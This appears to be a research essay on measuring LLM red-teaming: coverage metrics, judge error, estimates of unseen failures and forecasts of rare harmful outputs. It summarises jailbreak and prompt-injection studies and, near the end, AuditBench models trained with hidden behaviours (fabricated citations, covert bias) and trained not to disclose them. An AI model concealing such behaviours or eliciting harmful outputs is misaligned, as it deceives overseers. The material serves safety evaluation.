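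On Llama-3-8B, ranking the four methods by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by failing cells found. This is partly because a method can't find more failing cells than it fills, and random prompts filled only 33. The model also failed in most of the cells that any method reached, so filling more cells almost had to reveal more failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and found failures in 18% of them. MAP-Elites filled only 227 but found failures in 64%, which gave it about twice as many failing cells as PAIR. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the grid and found no failing cells.

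All the methods used the same query budget and target model, but they generated prompts differently. The result therefore applies to choosing between attack methods and doesn't show whether coverage can rank two suites from the same method. The grid also leaves out harm categories, so a method could fill every cell with requests about fraud alone.

Sorokin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of systematic coverage. They tested five systems, one for chatbot safety, two for car navigation and two for controlling functions such as windows and heating. Each method had two hours per run. One method, T-wise, chooses tests to cover combinations of four features, such as style, topic and type of typo. Another combines the same features at random. The table gives the average number of failures over the models tested in each system, and the average share of failure clusters (groups of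 similar failures) that each method reached.

| System | Failures, T-wise | Failures, random | Clusters, T-wise | Clusters, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 82.9 | 77.3 | 61% | 65% |
| Navigation I | 47.6 | 49.5 | 85% | 82% |
| Navigation II | 122.2 | 124.7 | 94% | 94% |
| Car control I | 57.3 | 24.9 | 28% | 54% |
| Car control II | 138.3 | 144.3 | 95% | 96% |

In four of the five systems, the two methods found nearly the same number of failures, much as Duran and Ntafos would have expected. In the first car-control system, T-wise found more than twice as many failures as random selection but reached about half as many clusters. Random selection was already broad because it drew evenly from every feature, so the comparison doesn't show what a narrow suite would have missed. An equal time limit also counts each method's planning time, which is the right comparison for a red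 team with a deadline. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* makes the general point that systematic testing becomes less efficient than random testing once its analysis takes too long per test.

### More failures, fewer kinds

The same study shows what happens when a search aims for failures directly. Its plain search, STELLAR, breeds new tests from those with the worst safety scores. STELLAR-D also rewards distance from earlier failures, and STELLAR-DS goes further by adding new tests that lie as far as possible from those failures. These are the averages for the chatbot safety system, over six models:

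| Method | Failures | Failure clusters reached |
|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% |
| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% |
| T-wise | 83 | 61% |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% |
| Random | 77 | 65% |

Apart from ASTRAL, the methods that found more failures reached fewer clusters. The study's text reports no significant difference in failures between STELLAR and the two diverse searches on this system. This seems inconsistent with its figures for GPT-4o, where STELLAR averaged 216 failures and STELLAR-D averaged 96, with little variation between runs.

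However, the cluster figures don't show how many clusters each method reached in total. To compare the methods fairly, Sorokin and colleagues drew the same number of failures from each, set by the total for the least successful method. A red team that keeps all of STELLAR's 207 failures may well have more kinds of failure than one with 77 random ones. The figures show that each additional failure from STELLAR is more likely to repeat an earlier one. The clusters also depend partly on the text of the prompts, so varied prompts will tend to produce more clusters even if they exploit the same weakness.

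A related problem with grids is that prompts in different cells can be nearly the same. *T-MAP* (2026), which attacks AI agents that use tools, reached the broadest coverage in its comparison, but the paper cautions that "archive coverage is not a definitive measure of true diversity" and measures differences in wording separately.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found a similar split when they kept the prompts fixed and varied the answers. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a model that almost always refuses may occasionally comply. If each answer has a chance ρ of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe answer in N independent answers is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, the same formula as for random testing. If ρ is 1%, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 64 is 47%.

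Hajra and colleagues compared three ways of producing 64 answers. Plain sampling draws each answer independently. Diverse beam search builds groups of answers in parallel and penalises a group for using the same words as the others. Their own method, PDPS, starts 1,024 short answers, repeatedly keeps a set that is plausible and varied, and completes only 64. An attack succeeds if at least one answer is unsafe. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. Variety is the average embedding distance between unsafe answers to the same prompt.

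| Benchmark | Success, plain | Success, beam search | Success, PDPS | Variety, plain | Variety, beam search | Variety, PDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 75% | 88% | 97% | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| JailbreakBench | 87% | 92% | 97% | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench | 90% | 99% | 99% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 95% | 96% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

On every benchmark, beam search had a higher success rate than plain sampling but produced less varied unsafe answers. PDPS did best on both measures, so a higher success rate doesn't have to mean less variety. The variety figures include only prompts for which a method produced at least two unsafe answers, so the methods aren't compared on exactly the same prompts. On other models, beam search often had a lower success rate than plain sampling.

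Variety may matter when developers try to fix the failures. Hajra and colleagues retrained a model to avoid the unsafe answers that each method had found, then attacked it again with plain sampling. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 36% after retraining on answers from plain sampling, 41% on those from beam search and 24% on those from PDPS. This fits the idea that a model learns less from repetitive failures. But the methods also found different numbers of unsafe answers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

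### Coverage as insurance

Defenders of category coverage can accept all of this and reply that it was never meant to predict the number of failures. One answer that helps someone build a biological weapon matters more than hundreds of rude jokes, so a red team may insist on testing every severe category even if the same prompts would find more failures elsewhere. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly recommends a minimum number of prompts per category, so that the suite represents the whole range of attacks it is supposed to measure. Samvelyan and colleagues want breadth to reduce the risk of missing a type of attack.

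The argument is sound even if coverage and failures are uncorrelated. In the example with two categories, ten random tests miss the small category entirely 35% of the time, while an equal split always includes it. If the small category is the dangerous one, it may be worth accepting a lower chance of finding a failure overall.

But this defence doesn't support using a single percentage. Shihab and Afrin show why with a simulated grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity between 0 and 1. The simulation repairs each cell the search covers, reducing its severity to 0.017. At 96% coverage, the average severity over the grid can be at most about 0.04, yet the worst remaining cell still has a severity of 0.62. Between 55% and 82% coverage, the worst cell doesn't improve because the search hasn't reached it. They also prove that no coverage percentage below 100% guarantees anything about the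 worst cell. A red team that uses coverage as insurance should therefore name the severe categories it hasn't tested.

It also has to test them deeply enough. If one prompt in 20 in a category draws a harmful answer, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes 59 independent prompts. Shihab and Afrin give a condition under which tests would limit the worst case even between the tested points. If severity can change by at most L per unit of distance, every possible attack lies within a distance r of a tested one, and no tested attack has a severity above ε, then:

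```
worst severity ≤ ε + L · r
```

L and r are very hard to establish for prompts in ordinary language. Two prompts that differ by a few words may get opposite answers, and entirely new kinds of attack may lie outside any grid the testers drew up.

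## What counts as one failure, and how many remain unfound?

To test whether coverage predicts failures, researchers have to count the failures. When they plant faults in a program, they know the total and can check automatically which ones a suite detects. For a language model, the count depends on who judges the answers, how bad an answer must be to count as a failure, which failures are treated as the same, and how often the testers try each prompt. Each of these choices can create or hide a correlation with coverage.

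### When the judge is wrong

The measured number of failures can depend heavily on which language model acts as the judge. When Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model, the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. In one of their examples, a user asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices, the model gives off-topic advice on investigating a hacked wallet, and the judge counts this as a successful jailbreak.

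A judge can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. If α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags, the expected result is:

```
measured failure rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)
```

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that a judge can make two equally unsafe models look different. In its example, both models give harmful answers half of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured failure rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes more false alarms and fewer misses on the second model.

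The same can happen when comparing two suites. If the judge's error rates are the same for both, it multiplies the difference between their failure counts by TPR − FPR. Suppose a wide suite and a narrow suite have 100 prompts each, and the wide one draws two harmful answers while the narrow one draws one. A judge that flags every harmful answer and 5% of harmless ones will report, on average, about 6.9 failures for the wide suite and 6.0 for the narrow one. The wide suite found twice as many failures, but chance could easily hide the small difference between the reported counts.

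If the judge's error rates depend on the type of prompt, they can also create a correlation between coverage and the number of failures reported. Suppose each suite draws five harmful answers. The narrow suite contains only plain requests, for which the judge flags 2% of harmless answers, bringing the total to about seven reported failures. Half of the wide suite's prompts use odd styles, such as text in code, for which the judge flags 20% of harmless answers. The total is then about 15, so wider coverage seems to have doubled the number of failures found.

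Judges make different errors on different attacks, models and topics. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these answers. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false alarms. That attack tries many random variations of a prompt, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

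These results probably understate how well judges do on a typical red-teaming run. One judge had already marked every answer in the set as harmful, so the obvious refusals were missing. The researchers also had no labels for the answers that judge had marked harmless, so they couldn't measure how many harmful answers it missed.

Other audits found both false alarms and missed failures. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge raised 112 false alarms and missed two failures in 855 answers. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge raised ten false alarms and missed 26 failures in 270 answers. False alarms distort the results most when real failures are rare. On the 20 hardest prompts in *Escaping Alignment* (2026), almost all the apparent jailbreaks were false alarms.

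Davis and colleagues propose having a model guess the request from the answer alone, then checking whether the guess matches the real request better than similar decoys do. For the attack above, this reduced the spread between judges from 82 percentage points to 12. But the method misses many real jailbreaks because a harmful answer may contain too little detail to reveal the request.

### Merging failures that are the same

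Suppose a wide suite uses one trick, such as asking in a rare language, to get harmful answers in 12 cells of a grid. A narrow suite of the same size uses three tricks to get 20 harmful answers in four cells.

| What counts as one failure | Wide suite | Narrow suite |
|---|---|---|
| Each harmful answer | 12 | 20 |
| Each cell with a harmful answer | 12 | 4 |
| Each trick that works | 1 | 3 |

The wide suite is better only if failures in the same cell count as one, a rule that favours coverage by construction.

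*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to decide whether a failure is new. A tester can use a fixed list of failure types, measure how similar the failure is to earlier ones, or ask whether the fixes for earlier failures would have prevented it. A fixed list cannot separate two problems that fall under the same heading. Measuring similarity requires a cutoff, and a strict cutoff counts rewordings as new failures, while a loose one merges unrelated problems. The rule based on fixes is closest to what a developer needs to know, but someone has to design the fixes first. For image classifiers, retraining on part of a group of errors served as a similar check.

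### Ten mild failures or four severe ones

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, annotators rated answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful. An answer at level 3 gives some relevant information, but with serious caveats or gaps. Suppose a wide suite produces ten answers at level 3 and a narrow suite produces four at level 5. With the cutoff at 3, the wide suite finds ten failures and the narrow suite finds four, but raising the cutoff to 4 leaves the wide suite with none and the narrow suite still with four. If the evaluator adds up weighted scores instead, the narrow suite scores higher if a level 5 answer counts for more than 2.5 times as much as a level 3 answer.

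This scale also measures how willing the model was to comply, not how dangerous its answer was, so annotators could give a high rating to instructions that would not work.

Some supposed failures are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found requests such as tips for using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. In some categories, models had answered 80% to 94% of the unmodified prompts, and the earlier study had counted each answer as a success for the attacker. Adding such a category to a suite increases both its coverage and its count of "failures", which creates a correlation between them without revealing anything dangerous.

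One way to avoid choosing weights is to report severity separately. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does this, and also measures false positives and whether a failure recurs in repeated trials.

### A prompt that fails once in a hundred tries

With 100 tries, a prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once. The number of tries can therefore reverse a comparison between suites:

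| Suite of 100 prompts | Expected failing prompts, one try each | Expected failing prompts, 100 tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1 | 63 |
| Narrow: ten prompts always fail, 90 never do | 10 | 10 |

Published comparisons have mixed the two kinds of count. In one described by Chouldechova and colleagues, a new attack succeeded on 89% of prompts with 392 tries per prompt, while an established attack succeeded on 31% with one try. They also ran plain harmful prompts 50 times each on a small Llama 2 model, with the randomness of its answers set very high. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in an earlier study that tested the same model but used a different judge.

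*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much failure single tries miss in current models. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. The study ran each question six times on 18 models. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. With four tries at each question in a family, they would get all 16 answers right an estimated 85.8% of the time on average.

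This stricter score magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right on only some tries. Judge error was a much smaller problem than in the jailbreak studies, probably because every question had a reference answer or a marking guide. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly acceptable.

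The families also show that a model's answer to one question can be a poor guide to its answers to similar ones. In the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three questions accounted for 11 in total. Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that some earlier model got wrong, and none of the questions was an attack, so jailbreaks may follow a different pattern. If they follow the same one, a red team that tries one prompt in a cell learns little about the other prompts in that cell.

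### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

An evaluator can estimate how many kinds of failure remain unfound from how often each known kind has turned up, rather than from how much of a list the tests have covered. There are probably more to find if many kinds have turned up only once, and few left if most have turned up many times.

I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953, building on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Suppose each test is an independent draw from the same source, and kind i of failure appears in a test with probability p_i. The chance that n tests all miss kind i is (1 − p_i)^n. Adding up over all kinds gives two expected values:

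```
chance that test n + 1 shows a new kind:      Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^n
number of kinds seen once in n + 1 tests:     (n + 1) · Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^n
```

The sums are identical, so dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of tests estimates the chance of something new. With f1 for the number of kinds seen once, f2 for the number seen twice and S for the number seen at all, the Good-Turing estimate and the related Chao1 estimate are:

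```
Good-Turing:  chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f1 / n
Chao1:        total number of kinds ≈ S + ((n − 1) / n) · f1² / (2 · f2)
```

Suppose 1,000 tests reveal 40 kinds of failure, of which 12 appeared once and six appeared twice. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so finding one should take about 83 more tests. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of kinds is 40 + 0.999 · 144/12, or about 52. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) notes that Chao1 is a lower bound, so this is better read as "at least 52". There could be hundreds of other kinds, each so rare that 1,000 tests would probably show none of them.

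The 1.2% estimate is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, using the common approximation √(f1 + 2 · f2) / n. A guarantee that holds for any distribution of failures is much weaker. The formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the estimate from 1,000 tests within about 16 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence.

Both estimates depend on the rarest failures, so errors in judging or merging failures affect them strongly. Suppose six of the 12 kinds seen once are false alarms or rewordings of failures that had already appeared several times. The tester then has 34 kinds, with six seen once and six seen twice. The chance of a new kind drops to 0.6%, and the estimated total drops from 52 to 37. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem when software groups a model's outputs by their wording. Paraphrases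 stay separate, which increases f1 and makes the unseen part look larger.

### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use these formulas to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. In *STADS*, Marcel Böhme applied them to fuzzing. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its species can be the path it takes through the program or the bug it triggers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the species can be mutants, in which case the estimated total is the number of mutants a test generator could ever kill.

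Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had appeared once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million, and AFL had found an estimated 77.6% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about a tenth of that, and the estimated share had risen to 97.9%. Böhme used these figures to suggest when to stop fuzzing.

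No input crashed the program in a week of testing. Counting only kinds of failure would therefore have given a Good-Turing estimate of zero, which is too optimistic, because a program that fails on 0.3% of inputs still has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Böhme got a useful number without any failures by counting paths. If a new vulnerability would appear as a new path, the chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability. This limit applies only to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files.

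### When testers learn from what they find

AFL creates inputs by altering earlier ones that reached something new, so its inputs aren't independent and each discovery changes what it tries next. Between the tenth and fifteenth minute, the share of the library's statements that AFL had run jumped from 70.5% to 83.3%, whereas the extrapolation had predicted 71.7%. Böhme attributes the jump to this adaptive sampling.

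The path estimates show a similar problem. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408. So the 12-hour estimate, which should have been a lower bound, was apparently too high by almost 1,000.

Red teams adapt even more. Suppose a team tries 500 varied prompts and finds ten kinds of failure, each once, which gives a 2% chance that the next prompt shows a new kind. The team then writes 500 follow-up prompts to explore these ten failures, and reproduces each several times but finds no new kind. Now f1 is zero, and so is the estimated chance. But another prompt like the original 500 would still have about a 2% chance of showing something new. The follow-up prompts came from a different source, and including them in the estimate made the search look complete.

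The estimate can also be too low because the red team improves its methods. If an expert later invents a new family of attacks, we can't estimate from the existing tests how many failures those attacks will reveal.

Li and colleagues address part of this problem with a method that gives an upper limit on the chance that the next output contains an unseen kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop as soon as it is low enough. A developer who repeatedly checked an ordinary Good-Turing estimate might stop when it was low by chance. On records of real work by coding agents, their limit was tighter than two simpler ones based on Good-Turing.

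The method also extends to tests that the developer chooses adaptively, or from a different mix of tasks than users will bring, provided the difference between the test tasks and users' tasks is known. A program that picks tasks at random with set probabilities can meet this condition, but a person inventing jailbreaks usually can't, because nobody knows how likely that person was to write each prompt or how often real attackers will write it.

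### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, from Anthropic and other institutions) uses a different kind of evidence. It estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces one chosen harmful behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 0.1% will look safe in a few tries, but it is closer to failing than one with a probability of one in a billion.

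The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts than the testers have tried:

1. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), so that the highest values tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.
2. Fit a line to the ten highest scores.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the result back to a probability.

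On this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. If one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. It falls to 3.1 at 10,000 prompts, a probability of 4.6%, and to 2.0 at 100,000, a probability of 13%. A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about one time in eight.

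Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

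Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. When harmful answers are rare, this method needs many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

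The forecast requires the evaluation prompts and the later prompts to come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that the highest scores must continue along the line, and that the sample must include the kinds of prompt that turn out to be worst. If a dangerous kind makes up one prompt in 5,000, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none, while 100,000 later prompts will contain about 20. They tested the forecast on 11 models, using real user prompts marked as toxic and measuring the chance that an answer begins with an offensive word, and it was too low for all 11.

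### What an evaluator can learn from each

| | Coverage | Good-Turing and Chao1 | Forecast by Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Share of listed targets tested | Chance of a new kind of failure, and a minimum number of kinds | Highest chance of one chosen behaviour among many more prompts |
| Useful when no test has failed | Yes | Only if testers count something other than failures | Yes |
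| Identifies untested areas | Yes, if they are on the list | No | No |
| Can reflect failures nobody listed | No | Yes, if the merging rule allows new kinds | No |
| Requires a stable source of prompts | No | Yes | Yes |

Coverage needs the fewest assumptions, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails. The estimates do, but only for prompts like those in the sample. Coverage can show when that sample is too narrow. If a whole row of a grid is empty, the sample may lack prompts whose absence would make a forecast too low. Deliberately filling the row changes the mix of prompts, so the evaluator must weight the new results or analyse them separately.

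Suppose a suite of 1,000 randomly generated prompts reaches every cell of a grid and finds 50 kinds of failure exactly once each. The chance that another such prompt shows a new kind is about 5%, so the team should keep testing despite full coverage. Another suite of 1,000 reaches 30% of the cells and finds only one kind of failure exactly once, so the estimated chance is 0.1%. More prompts from the same generator would probably add little, so this team should aim a different generator at the empty cells.

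## What study would show that a coverage measure works?

A coverage measure is useful for prediction if, at equal cost, suites with higher coverage find more distinct failures, not counting those researchers used to build the measure. None of the red-teaming studies described so far tests this whole claim. For studies of ordinary software, Chen and colleagues recommend measuring cost directly, stating the causal model and checking how much a coverage measure adds to a prediction that already uses suite size. The other requirements here are inferences from gaps in earlier studies.

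### Suites, generators and target models

Coverage may predict which generators' suites find more failures without predicting which suites from the same generator find more, or the reverse. Either result could hold for one target model but not another. The study therefore needs many generators, many suites from each, and several target models.

If the true correlation within generators is 0.3, a study needs about 85 suites for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 between generators, it needs about 20 generators. Zhao and colleagues had 13 model settings, and Sorokin and colleagues compared at most six methods on any one system.

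Each suite from one generator should also come from a run that starts from scratch. If a later run reuses the successful prompts of an earlier one, the two suites share failures, and counting them as independent overstates the study's evidence.

### Equal cost in what?

Red-teaming uses several resources, including queries to the target, tokens for the generator and the judge, and hours of human work. Two suites can use the same amount of one resource and very different amounts of another.

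In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had a language model investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Each investigation ended once the investigator had written 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools. Some tools had an auxiliary model write a batch of prompts, ran the target model on all of them and returned the answers. An investigator with one of these tools could therefore see far more of the target's answers within the same token limit.

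Human red-teaming has a similar problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack AI agents. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission, so selective submission makes participants look four times as efficient when only submissions are counted. Researchers should choose one main measure of effort in advance and report the others next to it.

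### Two baselines

A random baseline uses the same budget but chooses prompts without regard to coverage, for example by drawing them at random from everything the generator wrote. Comparing it with a suite chosen for coverage shows whether coverage helps at all.

The second baseline should be suites selected for variety without a list of targets. For example, Sorokin and colleagues' tool removes near-duplicates by discarding any prompt whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with another. If suites selected by a rule this simple find as many distinct failures as suites selected by coverage, the list is unnecessary. The Java experiment by Chen and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

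The study should also test whether measures based on hidden states predict failures better than the number of risk categories in the suite does, because RACC, the measure by Wei and colleagues, mostly tracked the variety of harmful topics.

### Fixing the measure before seeing the failures

Before anyone sees the targets' answers, the researchers should compute each suite's coverage and write down the list of targets, any thresholds, the rule for assigning prompts to cells and the rule for merging failures. Otherwise they could adjust these choices until a correlation appears.

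RACC, for instance, depends on several thresholds, which Wei and colleagues chose in preliminary experiments. They calibrated and tested RACC on different prompts, but took both sets from the same benchmarks. This is normal for a paper that introduces a measure. A validation should use the published settings on prompts and failures from other sources.

The rule for merging failures must not depend on the coverage measure. Counting failing cells, for example, would favour suites that cover more of the grid. Sorokin and colleagues nearly have this problem, because they use the same embedding model to group failures and to remove near-duplicate prompts during the search.

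Adaptive red teams are harder to study because their coverage depends partly on their results. A tester whose first attack works may spend the rest of the budget on variations of it, while one whose attacks keep failing tries one category after another. Coverage would then correlate negatively with the number of model failures found, even if trying new categories helped testers find more of them. One remedy is to assign coverage targets to testers at random, so that early results can't determine who explores widely.

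### An example with invented numbers

Chen and colleagues suggest predicting fault detection from suite size, then measuring how much the prediction improves when coverage is added. The same approach works with cost in place of size. Suppose three generators each write four suites for the same target model, at $100 per suite. The table shows two possible results. All the numbers are invented.

| Generator | Coverage of its four suites | Distinct failures, result 1 | Distinct failures, result 2 |
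|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 6, 9, 9, 12 | 11, 6, 7, 12 |
| B | 45%, 55%, 65%, 75% | 9, 10, 14, 15 | 10, 15, 13, 10 |
| C | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 12, 15, 15, 18 | 17, 12, 14, 17 |

Every suite costs the same, so a model that knows only the cost predicts the overall average, 12 failures, for each suite. The researchers then add coverage, and finally allow each generator its own starting level:

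```
cost alone:                     failures = a
cost and coverage:              failures = a + b · coverage
cost, generator and coverage:   failures = a_g + b · coverage   (one a_g per generator)
```

The next table gives the typical error of each prediction, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| Prediction uses | Error, result 1 | Error, result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | 3.3 | 3.3 |
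| Cost and coverage | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Cost and generator | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Cost, generator and coverage | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Result 1 would support the measure, because suites with ten more points of coverage find about two more failures, whether they come from different generators or the same one.

In Result 2, coverage doesn't improve the prediction of failures once the prediction includes the generator. Without the generator, the correlation between coverage and failures across all 12 suites is 0.57, and adding coverage to cost reduces the error from 3.3 to 2.7. This result would count against using coverage to choose among one generator's suites. It would be weak evidence for using coverage to choose a generator, since there are only three generators.

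A real study would need two further checks. Adding any variable reduces the error on the data used to fit the model, so the researchers should measure the error on suites and generators left out of the fit. They should also repeat the analysis with the simple diversity score in place of coverage. If diversity alone reduced the error to 0.7 in result 1, the coverage measure would add nothing to the prediction.

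### Planting hidden behaviours

To count how many of a model's failures a suite finds, researchers need to know some of the failures in advance. One way is to train the model to have them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

They planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training used only examples of answers that did not reveal it, while the stronger training also penalised answers that did. Combining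 the two planting methods with the two strengths of training gave four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, for a total of 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess was right, even if the other nine were wrong. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with three tools in which an auxiliary model wrote batches of varied prompts. With the same three techniques but no auxiliary model, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0%.

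The auxiliary model increased the number of prompts as well as their variety, so this result doesn't show that breadth helped. Without the auxiliary model, investigators often didn't use the technique at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, which has the target continue a raw text instead of answering a chat message, they never used it. Separating the effect of variety from that of quantity would require a comparison with an equal number of equally long but repetitive prompts.

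The results with Petri, another of the tools, show how a list of targets can also narrow a search. Petri is an auditing program that tested each model on 106 scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage, and investigators could read the most suspicious transcripts. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri, they identified models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs without it. But they identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it. Investigators who read Petri's summaries probed the model about a third as often as those with chat access alone.

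The structure of *AuditBench* suits this kind of study, although the paper doesn't measure coverage. *AuditBench* ran each of 13 tool configurations 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 11,648 investigations, each with a known right answer. The tool configurations could serve as generators. Someone could define a grid of topics and conversation styles, compute each investigation's coverage from its prompts, and test whether higher coverage predicts success when the number of queries is the same.

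The study should judge success by the tester's final report, not by whether the evidence appeared in the logs. One model tested with Petri became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery and missed the behaviour.

The study should also keep some behaviours out of all earlier work. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models with six of the 14 behaviours. Some of their averages cover all 14, so those averages may slightly overstate how well the tools would do on new behaviours.

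### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The results in *AuditBench* depend heavily on how the researchers planted and hid the behaviours. Averaged over the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviours from documents and had milder training against confessing. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the behaviours from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On these harder models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

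Even the ranking of methods can change from one group of models to another. Tools that read or alter the model's internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. A coverage measure could also look good on one set of planted behaviours and useless on another. Nobody knows which set most resembles accidental faults, so a validation study should report results for each set separately.

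Planted behaviours can also leave traces that natural faults may lack. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their hidden states at the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the trained model's hidden states as it answered unrelated prompts made it write text resembling its training material. An investigator with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only send prompts, and over 30 times better at identifying its details.

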